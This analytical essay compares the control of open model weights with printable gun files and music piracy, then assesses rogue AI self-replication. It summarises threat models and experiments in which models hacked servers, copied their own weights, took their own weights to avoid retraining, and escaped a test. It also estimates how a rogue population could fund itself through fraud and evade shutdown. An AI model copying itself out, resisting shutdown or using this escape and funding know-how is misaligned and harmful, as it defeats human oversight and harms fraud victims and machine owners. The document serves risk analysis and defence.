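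Defense Distributed sued the federal government in 2015. In 2018 the Trump administration settled, agreeing to let the group publish its gun files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia then sued the government, and a judge in Seattle blocked the release on 31 July, a day before it was due. In 2020 the government moved most civilian guns from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce rules require a licence to post a file ready to make a gun's frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the gun itself. The same judge blocked that change for gun files, and an appeals court lifted his order in 2021.

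The states also tried to stop distribution directly. New Jersey threatened Defense Distributed with legal action in July 2018, so the group took its files offline and sold them by post on USB drives. That November New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state without a gun maker's licence the code to print a gun. Since 2020 the group has published online again, but it screens visitors and turns away people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. The law changed what this company does, but it has much less effect on Deterrence Dispensed, a loose online collective that designs printable guns and claimed thousands of members by 2020.

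California lets people sue anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code, with some exceptions. In April 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that a New York proposal to make sharing such files a felony could apply to journalists, researchers and artists. Other laws regulate the guns themselves. Eleven states generally prohibit printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them, according to a count by the gun-control group Everytown reported in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026).

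### Whether code is speech

Defense Distributed argues that its files are speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a federal appeals court rejected the idea that all code qualifies. The judges held that code can be speech, but whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of it expresses ideas. They listed what a court should look at:

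- the technical form of the code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- its purpose
- what, if anything, it communicates

The court dismissed the case without deciding whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed had not explained what its files were or how people used them and had declined a chance to add those details. Everytown Law's *In groundbreaking decision, Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier* (2026) treats the ruling as support for regulating the files, but Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of claiming protection for their code.

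In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when code is protected. In 2000 another court treated the source code of encryption software as protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. According to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the justices had not yet said whether they would hear the case.

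Model weights would probably get less First Amendment protection than source code under the Third Circuit's test. A programmer can read source code, but nobody reads billions of weights to learn what their author thinks. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made this argument in a 2024 Lawfare article, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Researchers do study weights, though, and the discovery behind abliteration came from examining them. A scientist who shares a model so that others can check a result has a better claim to protection than someone who uploads an uncensored copy for general use.

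Even code that counts as speech can be restricted. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld the ban on distributing it, because the law targeted what the program did. A carefully written rule on model weights might survive for the same reason, but a company could fight it in court for years, as Defense Distributed has done.

### What police recover

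American police call a gun without a serial number a ghost gun. Most come from kits of nearly finished parts, and others are 3D-printed. Many printed guns combine a plastic frame with a metal barrel bought separately. Ghost gun statistics don't separate these types.

| What was counted | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Privately made guns traced in the US | 1,629 in 2017 | 27,490 in 2023 |
| Printed guns recovered in 20 US cities | 32 in 2020 | 325 in 2024 |
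| Guns from Polymer80 kits in cities reporting to Everytown | 2022 | 43% fewer in 2024 |
| Ghost guns recovered as crime guns in California | 2021 | 37% fewer in 2025 |

The first row comes from *Privately Made Firearms* by ATF, the federal agency that enforces gun laws. ATF linked the 92,702 guns it traced over the seven years to about 1,692 homicide-related offences. Its count includes small devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun. ATF attributes part of the rise to police getting better at recognising privately made guns, and it thinks the true number is much higher because many police forces do not submit them for tracing. The total barely grew between 2022 and 2023. *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* (Weingarten, 2025), a piece on a gun-rights group's website, uses ATF's data to put privately made guns at 5.4% of all traces in 2023.

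Nobody knows what share of the 27,490 came from a printer, because ATF's tracing system could not record printed guns properly until an upgrade in August 2024. A former ATF official told the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* that he rarely saw fully printed guns in his work and that most ghost guns came from kits. The city figures, which Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) takes from an Everytown report, fit that view but also show a tenfold rise in four years. In New York City, the number rose from 33 to 123 in one year. A lawyer at another gun-control group said the growth was fastest where gun laws were strictest.

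Kits were easier to regulate than files because companies sold them. An ATF rule that took effect in August 2022 treated many kits as guns, so sellers needed licences and had to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. Everytown (2025) credits regulation and lawsuits for the fall in guns made from Polymer80 kits. Polymer80, a well-known manufacturer, closed in July 2024 because of its legal costs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

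The fall began well before that ruling, so the ruling did not cause it. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) cites the governor's office for a further 17% drop in California in 2025, but the state also has its own ghost-gun laws. Recoveries of crime guns of all types were falling too. The kit rule probably helped, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of other factors.

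The rule's future is uncertain. The Supreme Court had decided only that it was consistent with the statute. In August 2026 the trial judge found the rule unconstitutional, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal court strikes down Biden-era ATF ghost gun restrictions*. His order protects every member of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, according to *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* on the gun blog CAT Outdoors. The Justice Department had already announced in April that it would rewrite the rule.

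### Printers that refuse

New York and California passed laws in 2026 that target 3D printers. Software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and refuse to print anything too similar. A company that makes shape-matching software told Lieb that the technology is ready. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports both laws but expects them to fail because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. A critic at EFF expects the software to block harmless pipes and S-shaped wall hooks.

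Neither law will have a practical effect soon. New York's requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the state's expert panel finds the technology is not ready. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), California's requirement depends on a standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. If ASTM has not published one by July 2029, the state can stop checking for it. If ASTM does publish one, the state has two years to write its rules. An earlier version of the California bill would have made it a crime for owners to disable the blocking, as Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reported in June, but the legislature's summary of the final law mentions no such crime.

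Matching a shape against known gun parts is easier than judging AI prompts, but the laws cover only new 3D printers, and more than 3 million are already in use worldwide. If these laws can't stop people from printing gun parts, similar rules for graphics cards are unlikely to work for language models.

### From Napster to streaming

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers, using a list on its servers of who had what. Record companies sued, a court ordered Napster to block their songs, and it shut down in July 2001. Successors such as Grokster avoided a central list. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company that distributes a tool in order to promote copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement, and Grokster closed that year. BitTorrent, which by then carried much of the file-sharing traffic, was a method of sharing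 files rather than a single service, so no ruling against one company could end it.

Under the Grokster rule, liability depends on what a company says and does to promote illegal use. If the rule were extended to AI models, someone who advertised an altered model for ransomware attacks would be liable, but an uploader who gave the same file a neutral name would not.

Record companies also sued more than 30,000 individual Americans between 2003 and 2008, then largely gave up. Since 1998, US law has protected websites that host users' files from copyright claims if they remove infringing copies when told about them. Copyright owners have asked Google to remove billions of links from its search results, which indicates how quickly copies return.

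Model weights have already spread in the same way. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating.

Website blocking has worked better than its reputation, provided that authorities block many sites at once. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012 and 53 more sites in November 2014. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang tracked British users' browsing and compared people who had visited the blocked sites a lot with people who had not. The 2012 block did not send people to legal services; they went to other pirate sites or got round the block. The 2014 blocks, which the same economists studied in *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), had a clear effect:

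- Visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%.
- Total piracy by the affected users fell by 22%.
- Visits to paid streaming sites rose by 6%.

Their research centre has received money from the film industry, but their finding that the first block failed was hardly what the industry wanted.

Cheap, legal ways to get music and television reduced piracy as well. When the television network NBC pulled its programmes from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007, piracy of them rose by 11.4% relative to other networks' programmes, according to a 2010 study by Danaher and colleagues. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated in 2015 that every 47 extra songs played on Spotify replaced one pirated track, and every 137 replaced one sale. American recorded-music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in the mid-2010s. By 2023 it had reached $17.1 billion, mostly from streaming, though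 that is less than in 1999 after inflation.

### How model weights compare

| | Printable gun | Pirated song | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical file size | a few megabytes | about 4 MB | about 15 GB |
| Who can make a new one | a hobbyist with design software | anyone who owns a copy of the song | a company with a few million dollars |
| Materials needed | printer, plastic, ammunition, often metal parts | none | a computer the user may already own |
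| Ageing | hardly any | hardly any | fast for hacking, slow for fraud |
| Use in defence against the same harm | little | none | large |
| US legal status | unsettled | illegal to share | legal, with limited state rules |
| Harm per user | roughly one attacker's reach | a lost sale at most | no clear limit |

File size is less of an obstacle to sharing models than it seems. A 15 GB model takes 20 minutes to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, while a song took about ten minutes over a modem in Napster's day. GLM-5.3, at about 400 GB, would take nearly nine hours, which is inconvenient but feasible.

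The most useful difference is the number of producers. New gun designs come from hobbyists, and no government could supervise them all. Training a good model that fits on a consumer graphics card takes millions of dollars, so only some companies and institutions can do it, and a rule on release could reach most of them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. He argues that the expense of training keeps such models out of most people's hands, much as the difficulty of getting uranium or plutonium limits who can build a bomb. The comparison exaggerates the danger of today's local models, but he is right that training is the expensive step. Altering a model costs very little, so the advantage of having few producers ends once the model is published.

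The need for physical materials makes printed guns easier to police than some misuse of local AI models. A gun file can't be used to shoot anyone without a printer and ammunition, and police can find both. In one ATF case, agents who suspected a convicted felon in Wisconsin of selling home-made guns found printers in his basement and a working plastic pistol that an airport metal detector missed. He went to prison for having the guns, which police could prove without knowing where he got the files. A fraudster with a local model may have only a laptop, though a biological attacker would need materials, as a gun maker does.

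The 2013 file for the Liberator, a printable pistol, still makes the same gun, but the usefulness of an old AI model can change. Its knowledge of software flaws loses value as people install fixes, though it can still write convincing scam emails because people remain vulnerable to them. It can also become more capable when someone writes a better program for running it as an agent.

Restrictions on AI models hinder defenders more than restrictions on gun files do. A printed pistol does little to help police find other printed pistols, whereas Hugging Face's investigators needed a downloadable model. California addressed a small version of this problem by exempting people who share gun code to test blocking software. An exemption for security research on AI models would have to cover far more people.

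### Who gets through

How much leakage is tolerable in a control depends on how much harm each user causes. Suppose that 990 casual users and 10 determined ones each cause one unit of harm, and a control stops 90% of the casual users and none of the determined ones. The control reduces total harm by 89%, from 1,000 units to 109. If each determined user causes 1,000 units instead, the same control reduces total harm by only 8%, from 10,990 units to 10,099.

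Music piracy is close to the first case, since each pirate who evades a block harms the industry about as much as any other. Fake nudes of classmates are probably close to it too, which is another reason to keep the tools out of app stores. The British experience suggests acting against many sites together, since models that Civitai banned reappeared on Hugging Face, much as people moved to other sites when The Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012. Large-scale fraud and hacking are closer to the second case, and a biological attack is its extreme.

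The National Rifle Association says that printer blocking restricts only people who obey the law, and Peng raised the same objection to an American ban on open models. The evidence from piracy weakens this objection for casual users, many of whom gave up or paid when copying became harder. The objection is stronger for the few people who want to do serious harm. MacCarthy's proposed condition on selling models in the United States resembles the kit rule. It would work on companies like Polymer80 but not on a collective like Deterrence Dispensed.

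Streaming is the hardest lesson from music piracy to apply to AI. Spotify won over pirates by selling them the songs they were already copying. A hosted AI service can attract people who want a local model for its price or convenience, and a company can win back security researchers by giving them vetted access to a model that does not refuse their work. But a lower price won't win over someone who wants help with fraud, because legal services won't sell it.

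## METR's rogue replication model and commodity hardware

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), the evaluation organisation METR set out how a rogue AI population could come to support itself with nobody directing it:

1. A model's weights leave human control, because someone publishes or steals them or because the model copies itself out.
2. The copies earn money, for example through fraud.
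3. They spend it on computing.
4. They run more copies on that computing, and these earn more.
5. When authorities try to shut the population down, enough copies survive to carry on.

METR's main example of how rogue AIs could earn money was business email compromise, the type of fraud that cost Ubiquiti $46 million. It estimated that taking 5% of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It thought the population of rogue AIs could grow to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers, and it found no decisive barrier to that growth. METR was assuming models more capable than those of 2024.

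If a capable model fits on a gaming card, several of these steps get easier. Nobody has to steal the weights, because the developer has published them. Copies can run on home computers as well as in data centres, where a cloud company can end a customer's contract. But a model that small is weaker than frontier models, so it has a harder time earning money and breaking into other machines.

### Early tests of self-copying

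The first self-replication experiments gave agents access to the machine they were copying themselves to, so the tests mainly measured whether a model could move files and start a program, not whether it could break in. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that systems built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 could copy themselves. At 4 bits, each model is slightly too big for an RTX 5090. The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found the same ability in 11 of 32 systems. One of the 11 used Qwen2.5 32B, which succeeded in 70% of attempts and would fit on the card at 4 bits.

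RepliBench, which the British institute AISI published in 2025, covered more of METR's steps. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new computers, and keeping them running there. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five frontier models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the families. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat but were improving quickly. They scored each skill separately, which overstates how well a model that makes occasional mistakes could replicate, because a real attempt needs every step to work in sequence.

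### Models that broke in and copied themselves

In May 2026 the safety group Palisade Research tested the steps in sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a server with a known type of flaw, install a working copy of a model there and start it. The open-weight models copied themselves, while the closed models, which have no access to their own weights, installed an open-weight model instead.

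| Model | Attempts, without refusals | Attempts that left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 47 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 81% |

Qwen3.6 27B took full control of the server in 28 of 48 attempts and copied its weights to it in 27, but only 16 of those copies answered requests. In another test, Air and colleagues started the same model once on a rented machine in Canada. Without further human help, it spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time.

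The table shows how quickly this ability grows. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored 6%, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% nine months later. Qwen3.5 35B never succeeded, while its successor of the same size succeeded four times. If models on gaming cards trail the frontier by about a year, some should match Opus 4.6 on this test in early 2027.

Palisade's targets were easy, however. Each server had one simple flaw, stored its own login details where the flaw exposed them, and had no software to detect intruders. The prompt also gave the model the target's address. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that a model can reach, break into and run on.

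The smaller models also ran on a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, two and a half times as much as the top gaming card. Palisade points out that both models of the 3.6 generation are below Epoch AI's size limit for an RTX 5090. They would fit on that card, but a 4-bit copy might not do as well over a long task.

A University of Toronto team gave its AI agent much more help and got further. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, built around an open-weight model that needs only one graphics processor. The team released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. After a week, it had on average taken control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also exploited three flaws published after the model's training ended, which it learned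 about by reading public advisories.

On their own, models of this size repeat attacks that have already failed, lose track of passwords they have found and write code with errors in it. Guan and colleagues compensated with software that divides the work into stages and supplies missing facts. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a success rate of about 37% for a full attack. Because the worm could keep trying, it spread much further than one would expect from that rate. However, like Palisade's network, the network it spread through had no defenders.

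### Television boxes

In October, Anthropic looked at much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of device. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them.

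GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to spread to all eight machines of a simulated network, which it did in four of five trials, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. But GLM-5.2 is far too large for a television box, so the test does not show that a population could sustain itself on such devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on these tests by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate.

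Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that the prompts told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Anthropic accepts part of this. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper calls the results an upper bound because of the missing password and states that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

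Anthropic found that small models fail, which seems to contradict Palisade's finding that a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded a third of the time. The results probably differ because Palisade's model copied itself to servers much like the one it was already running on, while Anthropic's targets were small, unfamiliar devices.

### How many workers gaming cards could supply

Suppose a model that fits on one gaming card could do all of METR's steps. The size of the population would then depend on how many cards it could get and how much work each could do:

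workers = cards × share controlled × share of the day available × tokens per second × 86,400 ÷ tokens per day's work × share of jobs completed

An agent might write 100,000 tokens on one job, and a person could plausibly do ten such jobs in a day, so a day's work would take a million tokens. The central completion rate is Palisade's 33%. The other inputs are rough assumptions, so the table gives a wide range for each.

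| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in use with at least 24 GB | 3 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Share the population controls | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Share of the day each card is available | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Tokens per second per card | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Tokens for one person's day of work | 3 million | 1 million | 300,000 |
| Share of jobs completed | 10% | 33% | 60% |
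| **Worker-equivalents** | **about 40** | **about 18,000** | **about 4.3 million** |

The central speed is well below the RTX 5090's ceiling to allow for older cards and long conversations. A card with enough memory can work on two conversations at once, which would at most double the result. The low and high columns assume that every guess errs in the same direction, so the true value is unlikely to be near either end.

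The share of cards the population controls matters most, and 1% is probably too high for hijacked machines. If there are 1.5 billion PCs in the world, about one in 300 has a suitable card. A worm that infected PCs at random would have to infect 15 million of them to get 1% of the cards, or 50,000. The WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017. An infection of 300,000 PCs would yield only about 1,000 suitable cards and, on the other central assumptions, about 360 worker-equivalents.

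A home internet connection limits how fast a rogue model can copy itself more than it limits the model's other work. A model writing 50 tokens a second produces around 200 bytes of text a second, which any connection can carry. Uploading 15 GB of weights at 20 megabits a second takes 100 minutes. Downloading the weights from a public site is faster, and some of the agents in Palisade's tests did that without being told to. Removing a model from Hugging Face might therefore slow the growth of a rogue population a little.

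Home computers are also unreliable. Owners switch them off, reinstall the operating system and use the graphics card for games. A card running at full power is hot and noisy, and games would slow down, so some owners would find the program quickly.

### Renting cards

A population with money could rent chips instead. Air and colleagues put the price of the chip their smaller models used at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50, a chip costs $36 a day. A model running on it at 50 tokens a second around the clock would attempt about 4.3 days of human work each day and complete about 1.4, so each completed day of work would cost about $25. Every $100 million of annual income would rent 7,600 chips, or about 11,000 worker-equivalents. At METR's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, the population could be several times larger.

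The population of AI copies grows only if each chip earns more than its rent. It doubles in about a week if each chip earns 10% more and the copies spend everything on new chips, and halves in about a week if each earns 10% less.

Human criminals can rent the same chips and run the same model, and their competition would lower what this work earns. They also have bank accounts, accomplices and experience in moving stolen money. The copies need no wages and can work all night, but a criminal who runs a local model gets the same advantages. The copies would have to take METR's 5% of the email fraud market from people who are already good at it.

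Even a population that paid its way would have to keep opening accounts and passing whatever checks the rental companies make.

### A model that needs 160 GB

GLM-5.3 Flash, which can turn a known browser flaw into a working exploit, needs 160 GB of memory at 4-bit precision. Few home machines have that much fast memory. If there are 200,000 such machines worldwide and the rogue AI population controls 1% of them for a quarter of the day, the controlled machines would supply about 500 worker-equivalents. This assumes they run at 20 tokens a second and complete 60% of jobs because the model is better.

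The alternative is to split the model over several gaming cards in different homes. Each computer holds some of the model's layers, does its part of the calculation for a token and sends the result over the internet to the next computer. The result is small, but each transfer adds delay. Six cards with 32 GB each would hold the weights with some room to spare. If each transfer takes 40 milliseconds, a token needs at least 240 milliseconds, which limits the group to about four tokens a second however fast the cards are.

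All six computers must also be on at the same time. If each is available for a quarter of the day at random times, all six overlap for about 20 seconds a day. The population could replace a computer that goes offline, but the new one would first need 36 minutes to download its 27 GB share of the weights at 100 megabits a second. Even with instant replacement, the 50,000 cards of the central case would supply only about 430 worker-equivalents. Running several conversations through each group at once would raise this number, up to the limit set by memory.

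A model split across devices can be very slow. Anthropic researchers spread a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 over 15 television boxes with 4 GB of memory each. Saxton reports a speed of 0.39 tokens a second, so a job of 100,000 tokens would take three days on $825 worth of hardware.

On these assumptions, a model that fits on one card supplies about 40 times as much labour as one that needs 160 GB. Small models improve steadily, and a model as capable as GLM-5.3 Flash would be far more useful to a rogue population if it fitted on a single card.

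### Started on purpose or escaped

People could deliberately start a population of self-replicating AIs. Palisade's and Toronto's experiments are evidence about this case because the researchers told the models to spread. Criminals and governments already use worms, and every model that copied itself in Palisade's tests is free to download. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert, Watkins, who considers human attackers using AI a more immediate worry than AI systems roaming the internet. The threat of punishment may deter some people from starting such a worm, but arresting someone who did would not stop copies that no longer depend on that person.

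A model could also begin to copy itself without being asked, but the evidence that models tend to do this is mixed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents stating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. In another study, more than half of the models tried to replicate under pressure when they had access to a computer cluster. In AISI's tests, models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI observed no spontaneous attempts.

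Those experiments set up situations that made copying a natural move. An AI system can also go well beyond what its developer intended without such a setup, as when agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. But breaking into a company to complete a task falls far short of setting up a population of agents that pays for itself.

An escaped frontier model would also be too large for consumer hardware. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model would fill the memory of 78 RTX 5090s. The escaped model could instead install a smaller open-weight model on home computers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's test, but the copies would be a different, weaker system that might not pursue the same goals.

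An agent on someone's gaming PC could escape just by copying its own file to other machines, and only the PC's owner could see its logs.

### Whether a population could improve itself

A rogue population whose capabilities stayed the same would become less dangerous as defenders' models improved. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copies of a weight file are exact, so the population can't evolve by natural selection as a virus does. The copies can still leave notes for one another. In Anthropic's tests, notes left by earlier copies raised small models' success rate at setting themselves up from 45% to as much as 84%.

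Hintze tested other ways for a model to reproduce. He asked language models to write a program that trains a tiny new network, which then reproduces the program. Five flagship models succeeded, as did Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. All 18 models he ran locally at 4 bits failed. The new networks had about a million parameters or fewer and did nothing except copy the program. He also trained a new model on the output of an actual language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The new model acquired only part of the original's knowledge, and training it took billions of tokens and days of computing.

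Training a better model from scratch would be much harder. Training a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The central case has 12,500 cards running at any moment, and at 40% of full speed they would need about two months, during which they could earn nothing. In ordinary training, the cards would also have to exchange updates constantly. One full set of updates is 64 GB at 16 bits per number, which would take seven hours to upload from a home connection. Some methods exchange updates less often, but they would have to work on thousands of machines that keep switching off.

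The population could more easily wait for a company to publish a better model and download it. People who had started a worm would have good reason to do this, but copies acting on their own would be replacing themselves with a system trained by someone else, perhaps with different tendencies. Either way, every new open-weight release that fits on a gaming card could make an existing population more capable.

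### Finding it and switching it off

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warns that soon nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI that has copied itself to thousands of computers worldwide. A data centre's operator can cut the power, but home machines have thousands of owners, most of whom don't know anything is wrong. Guan and colleagues write that a patch stops an ordinary worm because the worm always uses the same flaws, but their worm works out a new attack for each machine. Security teams would have to close many weaknesses at once.

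Copying still leaves visible signs. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, and network scanning. The experts in Live Science argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes inside a monitored company would attract attention. That objection is strong for a model like GLM-5.3 but weaker for a 15 GB file, which is smaller than many games. Detection is also slow. Air and colleagues note that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, while companies take a median of 10 days to notice an intrusion.

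Outside the laboratory, growth would probably be much slower. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on small devices to double every few days. A population that doubles every three days has about 10 copies after 10 days and needs about seven weeks to reach 50,000. Defenders who recognise the outbreak in the first weeks have few machines to clean, and they can use stronger closed models to study how it spreads and which weaknesses it uses most. Patching flaws and reinstalling computers slows the growth, and the population shrinks once copies disappear faster than they replicate.

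Rogue copies discovered late would be much harder to deal with. Even a few surviving copies could spread again from machines that nobody updates, so authorities might have to accept a permanent nuisance, as they do with older worms. The harm would depend on what the remaining copies could do. A few hundred copies of a weak model would commit some fraud, but a few hundred copies of a model that could find new flaws in widely used software would be a serious problem. They would also make it harder for governments to pause AI development, because the copies would not be bound by any agreement.
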